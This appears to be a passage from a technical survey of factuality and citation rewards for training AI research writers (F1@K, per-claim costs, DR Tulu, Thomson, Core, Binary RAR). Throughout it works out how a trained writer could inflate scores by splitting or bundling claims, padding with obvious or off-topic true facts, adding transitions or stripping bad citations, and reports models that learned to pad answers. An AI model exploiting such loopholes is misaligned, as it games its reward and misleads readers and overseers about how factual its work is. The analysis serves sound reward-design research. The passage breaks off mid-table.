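Once the report has K supported claims, recall stays at 1, so only precision can improve, and the break-even value jumps to roughly S/T. With K = 10, it rises from 0.41 when 9 of 12 claims are supported to 0.78 when 10 of 13 are. A writer trained on this reward should guess freely until it expects to have K supported claims, then become cautious.

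When K is high, a model can raise its expected score by adding claims that are probably unsupported. FactAlign labels a training response desirable if its F1@100 beats the model's own average, and undesirable otherwise. When Amatya and colleagues tested its released model, the responses averaged about 32 supported claims out of 45. At those averages, another claim needs only a 22% chance of being supported to raise the expected F1@100, although 73% of the existing claims are supported.

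There is no agreed way to choose K in these scores. Li and colleagues use 32 for one benchmark and 64 for two others. Song and colleagues use a median rule, which makes each model's score depend on which other models are evaluated with it. Amatya and colleagues scored the same responses with the K values that different groups of models produced. One group included five versions of a model that usually answers in a word or two, which lowered the median for biographies to 5. A single model scored alone gave a K of 29. The untrained model's F1@K was 0.442 with a K of 5 and 0.331 with a K of 29.

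The order of the models hardly changed, so an unsuitable K may do little harm when comparing averages, but small differences are more sensitive to it. Recomputing K after a retrained model joined the group would have raised it from 20 to 23 for biographies and eliminated the only statistically significant gain by a model that still wrote full-length answers, so Amatya and colleagues kept K fixed.

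In training, the choice of K can determine which of two reports gets the higher reward. Suppose one report has 10 claims, all supported, and another has 24 claims, 16 of them supported. With K = 10, the short report scores 1.00 and the long one 0.80. With K = 30, the short report scores 0.50 and the long one 0.59.

Chen and colleagues reject K altogether as "semi-arbitrary". Like Jafari and colleagues, they object that a median claim count is a poor measure of completeness. They also object that recall can exceed 1, but the usual version caps it at 1. The logarithm they use instead is also a poor measure of completeness, because it has no target and keeps rewarding detail after the question has been answered.

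### A fixed cost per claim

All the break-even values so far depend on the rest of the report, so the same doubtful claim can be worth adding to one report and not to another. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, remove this dependence by adding up the verdicts and charging a fixed cost ε for every claim:

reward = sum of (verdict − ε) = S − εT

The verdict is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one. One more claim changes the expected reward by p − ε, so it pays when

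p > ε

Liu and Wang use ε = 0.6 in their main experiments, so a correct claim earns 0.4 and an incorrect one loses 0.6. Subtracting ε from each claim's score is meant to stop the writer from producing large numbers of poor claims. With ε = 0, an incorrect claim would lose nothing, so every guess would be worth making. With ε = 1, a correct claim would earn nothing, and the writer could only lose by adding claims. They tested six values from 0 to 1 and found that 0.6 gave the best overall trade-off between accuracy and recall, while 1 made the model too conservative.

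The writer in this system also states its confidence in each claim. After training, a program drops claims with confidence below 0.8 before the model writes the final answer. Developers can make the system stricter or more lenient by changing this threshold, without retraining it.

One drawback of a sum is that it grows with length, so a report with 32 of 40 claims correct scores 8, while one with 19 of 20 correct scores only 7. Another is that it can fall below the penalty for breaking the rules. Liu and Wang give −1 to any response that has the wrong format or fails a check on relevance, verifiability or consistency with the model's reasoning. A response that passes these checks but has only 4 of 10 claims correct scores −2, so the writer would have received a higher reward for failing them.

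All-or-nothing rewards are the strictest about doubtful claims. If a report passes with probability Q, and a new claim would pass with probability q independently of the rest, the longer report passes with probability Qq. Adding a claim that might fail therefore lowers the expected reward unless Q is already zero, while adding a claim certain to pass leaves it unchanged. The reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* is milder in practice because only contradictions count as failures, so q is close to 1 for a claim that no source discusses.

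The table gives the results for the passage. The last row assumes that every claim needs support.

| Formula | Score now | One more claim pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, S/T | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Smoothed precision, S/(T + 1) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Smoothed precision + 0.01 × log(1 + S) | 0.61 | 0.592 |
| Smoothed precision + 0.1 × log(1 + S) | 0.74 | 0.529 |
| F1@10 | 0.43 | 0.214 |
| Sum with a cost of 0.6 per claim | 0.60 | 0.60 |
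| All-or-nothing | 0 | No value of p |

### What splitting does to each formula

The decomposer can change these scores without any change in the text. If it splits one supported claim into m supported claims, precision becomes

(S + m − 1) / (T + m − 1)

This is higher than S/T whenever the report contains an unsupported claim. In the passage, the decomposer might turn the opening date into three claims: that the bridge opened, that it opened in the 1930s and that it opened in 1932. The next table compares this with two other changes, assuming that every part of a claim gets the same verdict as the whole.

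| Formula | Original four claims | One supported claim split into three | The false claim split into three | Every claim split into two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Smoothed precision | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| F1@10 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Sum with a cost of 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.40 | −0.60 | 1.20 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the first four, only precision stays the same when the decomposer splits everything equally finely. Uneven splitting can distort it, because facts split into more claims get more weight.

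F1@K changes even when the splitting is uniform, because K is a number of claims. Below the target, splitting every claim in two has the same effect as halving K. A value of K therefore makes sense only with the decomposer that produced it. On Metropolitansky and Larson's Copilot answers, VeriScore extracted an average of 19 claims per answer and SAFE extracted 61. If every claim were supported, reaching a target of 19 would take a whole average answer with VeriScore but less than a third of one with SAFE.

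The sum is the easiest to inflate, since each additional supported claim adds 0.4 without limit. The risk is greater in Liu and Wang's system because the writer lists its own atomic claims, and the verifier checks that list without a separate decomposer. The writer could raise its reward by stating one fact as three claims. Each claim must be relevant, verifiable and faithful to the reasoning, but three overlapping claims about the opening date could meet all of these requirements. This kind of reward needs a separate check for duplicates and overlaps.

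All-or-nothing scores don't depend on the number of claims if the verifier reads the whole text at once. If it checks claims separately, finer splitting gives it more chances to reject a true report by mistake.

### Length penalties

Some systems discourage very short answers by lowering their precision score. FActScore's software has an optional penalty with a parameter γ, set to 10 by default. The penalty applies when a response has fewer than γ facts, according to a copy of the software's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a software index. Without the penalty, a single correct fact would be enough for a perfect score, as *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) explains.

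That paper gives the penalty as exp((1 − γ)/T) for responses with up to γ facts, where T is the number of facts in the response. The formula is probably a misprint for exp(1 − γ/T). With γ set to 10, the printed version would multiply the score of a response with ten facts by 0.41 but leave the score of a response with eleven unchanged. The second version rises smoothly to 1 at ten facts, and its multiplier is almost zero for one fact, 0.22 for four and 0.37 for five.

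If either version were used as a reward, it would favor adding false claims to short responses, because the penalty depends on the total number of facts and not just the supported ones. With the second version, the passage scores 0.75 × 0.22 = 0.17. If the writer adds a claim that is certain to fail, precision drops to 0.60 but the multiplier rises to 0.37, so the score goes up to 0.22. False claims keep raising the score until the response has ten facts. A penalty based on the number of supported claims would avoid this. The problem hardly matters for research reports, because texts with hundreds of claims are far too long to be penalized.

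Li and colleagues use a length penalty for the opposite purpose, to discourage long and repetitive answers. The penalty is necessary because their reward measures recall against a checklist, and a longer answer has more chances to mention the listed facts.

### Recall against a checklist

A checklist says which facts count, whereas K only says how many. The checklists that Li and colleagues build from the untrained model's answers average 10 or 11 facts, chosen from about 35 to 38 claims that Wikipedia supports. During training, a model labels each fact on the list as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. Two scores follow:

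checklist recall = consistent / (consistent + contradicted + missing)

checklist precision = consistent / (consistent + contradicted)

Recall's denominator is the length of the list, which doesn't change as the answer grows. Trying to cover a missing fact can raise recall but can't lower it, because a wrong attempt only moves the fact from "missing" to "contradicted". The penalty for errors comes from precision.

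Suppose a list has ten facts, and an answer gets three right, contradicts one and omits six. If the writer covers one of the omitted facts and gets it right with probability p, recall changes by p/10 on average and checklist precision by (p − 0.75)/5. Li and colleagues give the two scores equal weight in their preferred setting, so covering the fact raises the expected combined score when p/10 + (p − 0.75)/5 > 0, or p > 0.5. If the reward were checklist precision alone, p would have to exceed 0.75.

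Splitting the answer more finely doesn't change the recall or precision score, but each has a weight of only 1/4 in the factual part of the reward. The other half is the average truthfulness score a trained model gives all the claims extracted from the answer. That average has the same weakness as ordinary precision, since the decomposer can raise it by splitting a high-scoring claim, and the writer can raise it by adding safe but irrelevant claims.

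The checklist also depends on how the decomposer that helped build it split the facts. If the decomposer listed a person's birth date and birthplace as two facts and an entire career as one, the birth details count twice as much. A fact that the untrained model never mentioned in its sampled answers can't appear on the list, so the writer gets no recall credit for finding it. This is a serious limitation for research reports, where the writer is supposed to find new information.

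*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) introduces GAMUT, a benchmark whose checklist score penalizes errors directly. If M items are met, P partly met, S missing and C contradicted (so that P and S here don't stand for precision and supported claims), the score is

(M + λP + μC) / (M + P + S + |μ|C)

Here λ lies between 0 and 1, and μ is negative. If μ is −1 and there are no partly met items, trying to cover a missing item raises the expected score only when p is above 0.5, regardless of the rest of the answer. GAMUT calculates this score separately for three tiers of importance, then combines the results with weights chosen so that an answer covering only the critical content gets roughly a passing score. This addresses ordinary precision's assumption that all claims matter equally, though somebody still has to decide which content is critical.

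### Reports with no claims

If a writer says only that it has no reliable information, the decomposer extracts no claims and precision is 0/0, so the designer of the score has to choose a value. That choice can have a larger effect than training.

Min and colleagues leave refusals out of the average FActScore. ChatGPT refused to write 14.2% of the biographies in their study and scored 58.3% on the rest. Counting each refusal as zero would lower its score to 50.0%. InstructGPT almost never refused, so its score would stay at about 42%, and ChatGPT's lead would shrink from 16 points to 8.

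Amatya and colleagues score responses without claims as zero. A model they trained with FAITH, a method built around short answers, had a precision of 0.101 on a set of fact-seeking instructions. Leaving out the responses without claims raised its precision to 0.781, well above the untrained model's 0.618. Dividing 0.101 by 0.781 shows that only about 13% of its responses contained a claim, so the higher score describes roughly 32 of 248 answers.

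Scoring an empty response zero is a natural choice for training because it gives no reward for saying nothing, but its effect depends on the formula. Zero is the lowest possible value of precision and of F1@K, which *Only Say What You Know* also sets to zero when no claim has support. A response with fifty false claims then scores the same as an empty one, so a writer that knows nothing about the subject is not penalized for guessing. With Liu and Wang's sum, an empty list of claims also scores zero if it passes the other checks, but that is higher than the score of any report with fewer than 60% of its claims correct.

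Li and colleagues use opposite defaults in two versions of their truthfulness score. The standard version gives 0 to an answer without claims. The other scores only the claims that the checklist doesn't cover and gives 1 if there are none. That default makes sense for an answer that keeps to the checklist, but an empty answer also gets 1. With a weight of 1/2 on truthfulness, it would get 0.5 for the factual part of the reward, and only the terms for general quality, format and length could count against it.

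Another option is to give declining its own score. KnowRL, a method for training models on short questions, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If an answer has probability p of being correct, attempting it scores 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average. Amatya and colleagues calculate that refusing therefore scores higher whenever p is below 2/3. This works for a question with one answer, but the writer of a report may be sure of some claims and unsure of others, and a single reward for declining the whole question gives it no reason to leave out only the doubtful ones.

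## Rewards for claims supported by the report's own citations

Attribution rewards also turn claim verdicts into a number, but their designers must decide which citations count as evidence for a claim and how to score a claim without a citation. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) give a full formula for such a reward. DR Tulu is an open research agent with 8 billion parameters that searches the web and scientific papers and writes cited reports. Its main training reward came from rubrics, lists of criteria written for each question. The team added smaller rewards for format, searching and citations.

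### DR Tulu's formula

A program extracts claims from the report and records which retrieved snippets the report cites for each one. The verifier then gives each claim two scores:

- **Support (r):** 1 if the cited snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it, and 0 if they don't.
- **Relevance (p):** 1 if the snippets are relevant to the claim, and 0 if they aren't.

If a claim has no citation, p is 1, and the verifier judges whether the claim needs one. If it does, r is 0. If it doesn't, r is 1. The score for each claim is the harmonic mean

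f = 2rp / (r + p)

or 0 if r and p are both 0. The full reward is

0.6 × (average f) + 0.4 × V

where V is the share of distinct citation identifiers in the report that match a stored snippet. If the report cites nothing, V is 0.

| Claim | r | p | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited, with full support | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cited, with partial support | 0.5 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Cited, relevant source but no support | 0 | 1 | 0 |
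| Cited, irrelevant source | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No citation, none needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No citation, but one needed | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The relevance score has little effect, because a source that supports a claim is almost always relevant to it. It mainly raises the score for partial support from 0.5 to 0.667. It doesn't discourage unnecessary citations. The verifier reads all the snippets for a claim together, so adding an irrelevant source to a good one doesn't lower the score. And because V only checks that the identifiers exist, a report whose citations are all real but support nothing can still earn 0.4.

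These points, and the calculations that follow, are consequences of the formula. They show what it rewards, not what DR Tulu learned to do.

### Several facts under one citation

Suppose a report cites one page for the statement that Ingrid Moe designed the Kelvane Bridge and later ran the city planning office. The page confirms that she designed the bridge but doesn't mention the planning job. The statement has partial support and scores 0.667 if it is treated as one claim. If it is split into two claims with the same citation, they score 1 and 0, for an average of 0.5.

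Now suppose the statement also gives the opening date and the cost, and the page confirms both. Three of its four facts now have support. As a single claim, the statement still scores 0.667, but split into four claims it averages 0.75. Considered in isolation, bundling facts raises the score only when fewer than two thirds of them have support.

In a full report, bundling also reduces the weight of the error, because the whole bundle counts as one claim. The next table adds eight other claims to the report.

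| Rest of the report | Facts in the statement | Average f as one claim | Average f as separate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 2, one supported | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Nothing else | 4, three supported | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| Eight claims averaging 1.0 | 2, one supported | 0.963 | 0.900 |
| Eight claims averaging 1.0 | 4, three supported | 0.963 | 0.917 |
| Eight claims averaging 0.4 | 2, one supported | 0.430 | 0.420 |
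| Eight claims averaging 0.4 | 4, three supported | 0.430 | 0.517 |

When the rest of the report is well cited, putting four facts in one claim earns a higher reward than listing them separately, even if only three are supported. The bundled claim loses a third of its credit, while separate claims lose all the credit for one claim. With eight other claims in the report, bundling earns more once those claims' average score exceeds about 0.79. The formula therefore gives careful writers more reason than careless ones to combine a doubtful fact with supported ones.

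These sums assume that the verifier labels any mixture of supported and unsupported facts "partial", but the prompt may define that label differently. *DEEPRUBRIC*, which adapts DR Tulu's citation reward, prints a prompt that defines full support as support for "most" of the information and partial support as support for more than half. If the verifier reads this literally, a bundle with one of two facts supported could score 0, because one of two isn't more than half. A bundle with three of four supported could count as "most" and score 1, and the false detail then wouldn't lower the score. Because the two definitions overlap, the verifier could also give that second bundle 0.667.

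*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule to find research agents' citation errors. It checks whole sentences, and a sentence fails if the evidence supports only part of it. Under that rule, each version of the statement about Moe scores zero if it is written as a single sentence.

### Sentences that need no citation

An uncited sentence that the verifier classifies as needing no citation scores 1, the same as a perfectly cited fact. If a report has ten claims averaging 0.6, adding five sentences that only introduce the next topic raises the average to 0.733 and increases the citation reward by 0.08. A report with one well-supported citation and nothing else that needs one would get the maximum reward of 1, while a report with 40 cited claims, 30 fully supported and 10 unsupported, would get 0.85.

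The rubric reward should prevent reports with almost no facts, since they would meet few criteria. It is less likely to prevent a few extra transitions in an otherwise good report. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, the citation reward makes up a fifth of the total, so a gain of 0.08 in the citation reward adds only 0.016 to the total. That could still change the order of two reports with similar totals.

The prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* exempts summaries of claims that the report has already cited. To decide whether a claim is exempt, the verifier is given the question and the report but not the sources, so it can't check whether the earlier citation supported the claim. A writer could therefore score 0 for an unsupported claim and then 1 for repeating it in a summary.

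Hirsch and colleagues avoid the inflated average by discarding sentences that need no citation, so the ten-claim report would stay at 0.6 however many transitions the writer added. The writer would still have a reason to phrase a doubtful fact as though it were a summary, because the verifier would then never check it.

### Who sets the boundaries of a claim

DR Tulu cites a source by placing a pair of tags around the words that the source supports. It is instructed to tag the exact claim and leave out filler. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, a program uses the same kind of tags to split the report, without a separate decomposer. The text inside each pair is one cited claim, and text outside the tags counts as uncited. The model being trained therefore decides how much text goes into each claim, so training could teach it to combine or separate facts, whichever scores higher.

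The DR Tulu paper doesn't explain how its extraction step finds claims, but refers readers to the code. *DEEPRUBRIC* adapts DR Tulu's reward and both systems use tags, so DR Tulu probably splits reports the same way, but the formula alone doesn't establish this.

*DEEPRUBRIC* does set a minimum size. A tagged claim needs at least four lexical units, roughly words, and 18 characters. A tag around "opened in 1932" would fail, while one around "cost 4.2 million kroner" would pass. There is no maximum, so nothing in this check stops a writer from tagging a whole paragraph. The minimum is part of a more elaborate replacement for V:

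v × m × (0.7 + 0.1d + 0.2n)

Here v is the share of valid identifiers, m is the share of tagged claims that are long enough, d measures how evenly the citations are spread through the report, and n rises to 1 when the report cites six different sources. With only one source, the near-empty report would get about 0.9 instead of 1, which makes it somewhat less attractive.

Tagged text also keeps its pronouns. If the writer tags "It cost 4.2 million kroner", where "it" is a bridge, the verifier receives the question, those words and the cited snippet, but not the sentence before. A snippet about another bridge with the same cost could then seem to confirm the claim.

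A writer can also tag claims that are easier to support than its real conclusion. Shao and colleagues print a DR Tulu answer about how a genetic variant causes disease. Its conclusion, that the variant most likely gives a protein a harmful new function, is outside the tags. Several tagged statements follow, including that ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, classifies the variant as pathogenic and that a type of migraine is associated with "gain-of-function" variants of the same gene. Sources could fully support each of these statements without showing how this variant causes disease. If the program splits the answer at its tags, the conclusion's score depends on whether the verifier classifies it as needing a citation. One answer doesn't show how common this pattern is or whether the citation reward caused it.

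### Checking a whole paragraph against its sources

*Thomson* gives the writer much less control over claim boundaries. A language model reads a whole paragraph, plus neighbouring sentences if the paragraph is short. In one call, it finds the checkable content, rewrites it to stand alone and splits it into atomic claims. The relevance reward uses the same list of claims, so the writer can't get a different split for each score.

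The program then gathers the documents cited anywhere in that paragraph, and the verifier checks every claim from the paragraph against them. The score is the average of these weights:

| Verdict | Weight |
|---|---|
| Supported | 1 |
| Partly supported | 0.5 |
| Uncited | 0.1 |
| Irrelevant evidence | 0.05 |
| Contradicted | 0 |

The statement about Moe scores 0.5 as one claim. Split into two claims, with the unsupported one labelled "uncited", it averages 0.55. A statement with three of its four facts supported scores 0.5 as one claim and averages 0.775 as four. Bundling can still dilute an error in a longer report, but the writer would have to influence the decomposer through writing style rather than just move a tag. Adding transitions doesn't help either, because they contain no claims to average.

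The weights make a wrong citation slightly worse than none. Adding a citation to a claim in a paragraph without any still raises the expected reward if the source has more than about a 5% chance of supporting the claim, assuming that a source that doesn't support it is irrelevant. In DR Tulu's formula, a claim that needs a citation scores 0 with either a useless source or no source, so adding a citation never lowers the claim's score.

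Checking by paragraph suits writers who put one citation at the end of several sentences drawn from the same source. But it also credits claims whose source is cited in a different sentence, so a reader who follows the nearest citation may not find the fact there. The score also depends on where the writer ends paragraphs. Suppose four sentences each contain one claim, all supported by a document cited in the first sentence. In one paragraph, they score 1. If the writer starts a new paragraph after the first sentence, the other three become uncited and the average falls to 0.325. The reward therefore favors long paragraphs unless the writer repeats the citation.

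A further step, called claim propagation, can recover some of this loss. The model rechecks uncited claims and claims with irrelevant evidence to see whether claims that have already passed imply them. For example, one page might state that the Kelvane ferry company closed in 1930 and another that the bridge opened in 1932. Together they imply that the company closed two years before the bridge opened, so that claim would score 1 even if no page states it. This gives credit for combining sources, which rewards based on single snippets tend to discourage. Unlike the exemption for summaries, it requires the supporting claims to have passed.

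Propagation also gives full credit to claims that follow trivially from earlier ones. Once "The bridge opened in 1932" has passed, "The bridge opened before 1940" can pass too, which raises the average claim score of any imperfect report. The relevance reward in *Thomson* discourages off-topic padding, but the second claim is as relevant as the first.

Another reward discourages citing one source repeatedly. It divides the number of distinct sources by the sum of the square roots of their citation counts. If a report cites one source four times and another once, the score is 2/(2 + 1), or 0.67. In the second stage of reinforcement learning, which trained models on complete research tasks, only the smaller Thomson model received the support and citation rewards.

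### Cited claims or all claims

Designers also have to choose which claims go in the denominator. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, use two versions to test how well research agents revise their reports. They adapt VeriScore to extract atomic claims, record the web pages cited for each, and have a model check the claims against those pages. Then they calculate

citation faithfulness = supported claims / claims with a citation

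claim groundedness = supported claims / all claims

The table shows percentages for first drafts on ResearcherBench, one of their three sets of research questions.

| Agent | Citation faithfulness | Claim groundedness |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 82.6 | 51.8 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 80.3 | 41.4 |
| DR Tulu | 79.0 | 62.1 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 75.3 | 64.8 |

On one of the three question sets, Sonar ranks last on faithfulness, which counts only cited claims, but first on groundedness, which counts all claims. Sonar's higher citation rate may explain this. Dividing groundedness by faithfulness estimates that Sonar cited sources for roughly 86% of its claims and OpenAI's agent for only about 52%, though these figures are imprecise because the scores are averages over many reports. The reversal did not recur on the other two sets, where Sonar beat OpenAI's agent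 on both measures. LangChain's agent, however, was more faithful but less grounded than DR Tulu on all three sets.

The choice matters more in training, where the writer can respond to it. Suppose a report has eight cited claims, six of them supported, plus two transitions and two uncited facts that need citations. The next table shows how the score changes if the writer either removes the citations from the two unsupported claims or adds four transitions. It assumes that the method from *Thomson* gives every claim without support a weight of 0.1 and that propagation changes nothing.

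| Method | Original | Two bad citations removed | Four transitions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited claims only | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| All claims | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| DR Tulu, average f | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| *Thomson*, average weight | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Counting only cited claims lets a writer reach a perfect score by removing the citations from unsupported claims and leaving those claims in the report. If all claims count, the writer has to find better sources or delete the claims. But common knowledge and the report's own conclusions then also count as failures if the decomposer extracts them. DR Tulu's exemption and Thomson's propagation step are both attempts to solve this problem.

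A reward that divides by the number of cited claims also needs a rule for reports that cite nothing. When Chen and colleagues asked Sonar to reflect on its report and revise it, 68% of the revised reports had no citations. Sonar's faithfulness score on ResearcherBench fell by 67.4 points, so the evaluation probably counted those reports as zero. If a training reward left them out of the average instead, it would not penalize a model for dropping every citation.

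Another reason to count uncited claims is that many of them would pass with the right citation, and a reward that ignores them wouldn't encourage a writer to add it. Hirsch and colleagues traced errors in reports by AI-Q, Nvidia's open-source research system, back to the agents that introduced them. About 31% of the errors from the main agent, which assembles the report, were hallucinations. The rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source or relying on notes that had none. The study covered only 20 questions, and its automatic labels matched human ones for 76% of 50 test sentences, so the 31% figure is approximate.

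### Training with and without the citation reward

Shao and colleagues tested whether DR Tulu still needed its citation reward after 650 steps of reinforcement learning. They then trained two copies of the model for another 650 steps, one with the reward and one without.

| Benchmark | With citation reward | Without |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| ResearchQA | 71.0 | 71.9 |
| SQAv2 | 86.4 | 86.7 |
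| DeepResearch Bench | 42.1 | 41.4 |
| Average | 60.6 | 61.2 |

The comparison suggests that continuing the citation reward from step 650 to step 1,300 did little for overall quality. The reward may still have helped earlier, since both copies had already trained with it for 650 steps. Its effect on citations is also unclear, because the comparison gives only the combined score on SQAv2, a test of scientific literature reviews. That score averages two citation scores with two content scores, so a gain in one pair could hide a decline in the other.

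In the main training run, the team switched off the citation reward after step 650 because it had levelled off and required so many verifier calls that it slowed training. Each step scored 256 reports. If each report had 36 cited claims, close to the number of citations in DR Tulu's SQAv2 answers, and each claim took two calls, one step would need about 18,000 calls.

Citation performance had dropped, so the team switched the reward back on from step 3,350 until training ended at step 4,000. The SQAv2 scores in the table, from different points in training, give some idea of the changes. The middle two rows are from *DEEPRUBRIC*. Citation recall measures how much of the report its citations support, and citation precision measures how good the citations are.

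| Point in training | Citation reward | Citation precision | Citation recall | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | Not yet used | 65.3 | 51.6 | 81.4 |
| Step 1,000 | On until step 650 | 90.6 | 76.1 | 84.8 |
| Step 1,900 | Off since step 650 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 89.6 |
| Final model | On again from step 3,350 | 90.5 | 71.6 | 92.4 |

Citations improved greatly by step 1,000, after 650 steps with the citation reward. Between steps 1,000 and 1,900, with that reward off, both citation scores fell slightly while the rubric score kept rising. This fits the view that the citation reward helped the model learn to cite and that the rubric reward alone didn't fully maintain citation quality. But the rubric reward was active throughout, and no run omitted the citation reward from the start, so the early gains can't be credited to the citation reward alone. The later declines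 are also small and may be partly noise, since the two papers' overall SQAv2 scores for step 1,000 differ by 0.9 points. Citation recall was even lower in the final model, although the citation reward had been on for the last 650 steps.

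## What writers learn when rewarded by claim counts

A scoring formula shows which changes to a text would raise its score, but a model may never discover them during training. Several teams have trained models using claim counts as the reward. Some models filled their answers with true but unrequested statements, and others learned to write very little.

### Repeated and obvious claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, measured how high factual precision can go when a text has almost no content. They hand-wrote two kinds of bad biography for five people. One kind contained only facts true of nearly everyone, such as that the person exists, breathes and has some abilities. The other repeated one easy fact in different words, for example that Adil Rami plays football, is a footballer and has a career in football. Mistral 7B then wrote similar biographies of other people, and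 the team trained Mistral and the much smaller GPT-2 on the results.

The table gives the percentage of supported claims, with and without the team's remedy, Core.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core | SAFE | SAFE with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0 | 36.2 | 84.8 | 29.6 |
| Mistral, one fact repeated | 78.0 | 21.9 | 80.6 | 14.5 |
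| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2 | 0.7 | 70.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-2, one fact repeated | 35.4 | 5.4 | 36.0 | 4.4 |

GPT-2 scored 28 points higher on FActScore by listing obvious facts than Mistral did with ordinary biographies. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model has to produce at least one true fact about a person before it can repeat it.

Core works between the decomposer and the verifier and selects the claims that count. Each claim i has a weight w_i, and x_i is 1 if Core keeps the claim and 0 if not. Core chooses the set that maximizes

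w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + w_Nx_N

under two conditions. No claim in the set may entail another, and at least a share p of the set must follow from the sentences that the claims came from. Factual precision is then the share of the selected claims that evidence supports.

The weights measure how informative a claim is. Jiang and colleagues start from a short list of "bleached" claims that are true of almost any subject, such as "X is a person" and "X is famous". A model estimates how probable the claim c is, given each bleached claim h, and the weight is the smallest result:

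w(c) = min over h of −log P(c | h)

Core gives a claim a weight of at most 0.05 if a bleached claim, such as being a person, makes it 95% likely. If no bleached claim makes it more than 1% likely, its weight is at least 4.6. Core also subtracts a small constant from every weight, so claims that follow from the bleached list get negative weights and drop out.

The weights also determine which of several overlapping claims Core keeps. FActScore's example about Michael Collins lists three versions of the claim that he was the command module pilot for Apollo 11. With equal weights, Core could keep any of them, but with informativeness weights it keeps the most specific, so an error about his post would count once instead of three times. When a claim splits into two parts, Core keeps the whole claim if its estimated probability is lower than the product of the parts' probabilities. This prevents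 a writer from earning credit by listing alternatives. If a text says that a coin landed both heads and tails, one of the two parts must be true, but Core keeps only the impossible combination, so the score is zero.

In another test, the team took ordinary biographies and made each supported claim false with a probability of one half. They then added sentences from the models trained to write badly. Fewer than ten of these sentences raised the corrupted biographies' FActScore above the originals'. With Core, the corrupted biographies never scored higher than the originals.

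These experiments measure how much undeserved credit is available. They don't show that a model would learn to get it through reinforcement learning, because these models were trained on examples of bad writing, not on the score. Core can also lower the score of good text. The score for ordinary answers to medical questions fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. For a 200-claim report, Core would have to test 39,800 ordered pairs of claims for entailment, although small models can do this in parallel. Two claims can also overlap without either entailing the other. For example, "The bridge opened in 1932 and cost 4.2 million kroner" and "Ingrid Moe's bridge opened in 1932" both get credit for the date.

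### Facts that don't answer the question

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw a model learn to pad its answers during training. When asked who Leon Wildes was in an early experiment, it said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and many supported claims.

The team then trained Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations of the three terms in their reward: smoothed precision, a logarithmic bonus for detail (weight λ), and a relevance term (weight μ). The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

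| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision alone | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

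After training on precision alone, the model made more supported claims and fewer than half as many unsupported ones. But its win rate was poor, which the researchers attribute partly to the model including facts that had little to do with the question. They warn that rewarding precision alone leads to much shorter answers, but in this run the total number of claims fell only from about 46 to 40.

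Adding the detail term raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell to 36.9%, the lowest in the table. The researchers found that the model was adding general statements that were correct but less relevant. Such statements are easy to support, so they raise both precision and the count of supported claims.

The relevance term prevented most of this. Compared with precision alone, it raised the win rate by 11 points and lowered precision by only 1.6. But it was no longer enough when the weight on detail rose to 0.1. The averages in the table suggest that padded answers then received a higher reward. Going from 29 to 44 supported claims adds about 0.041 through the detail term, while a drop in win rate from 54.4% to 45.7% subtracts only about 0.009 through the relevance term, and smoothed precision hardly changes.

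Training on preference pairs had a similar effect. For each question, the team chose two responses of similar length but very different precision, without considering relevance. It then trained the model to prefer the more precise response. Precision rose to 67.8%, but the win rate dropped to 37.8%.

The win rate measures overall quality as judged by one model, not just relevance, and no people checked the answers. However, training used a different, weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, so the relevance term's benefit carried over to a stronger one. The study reports one result for each reward, so the smaller differences in the table are uncertain.

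### Checking the whole response at once

The binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR), which Chen, Asai and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives an all-or-nothing reward instead of counting claims. Before training, the team collects up to ten web pages for each question. When the model writes a response, a program selects the eight most relevant passages of up to 512 tokens each from those pages. A verifier, Qwen3-32B, reads the question, response and passages together and looks for contradictions. This is two to four times faster than checking claims separately because the verifier reads the evidence only once per response.

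The table compares Binary RAR with a VeriScore reward for Qwen3-8B. The hallucination rate is the percentage of incorrect claims. WildHallucinations contains questions about a wide range of people, places and things. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model to judge general answer quality.

| Reward | Hallucination rate, biographies | Hallucination rate, WildHallucinations | Average hallucination rate | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
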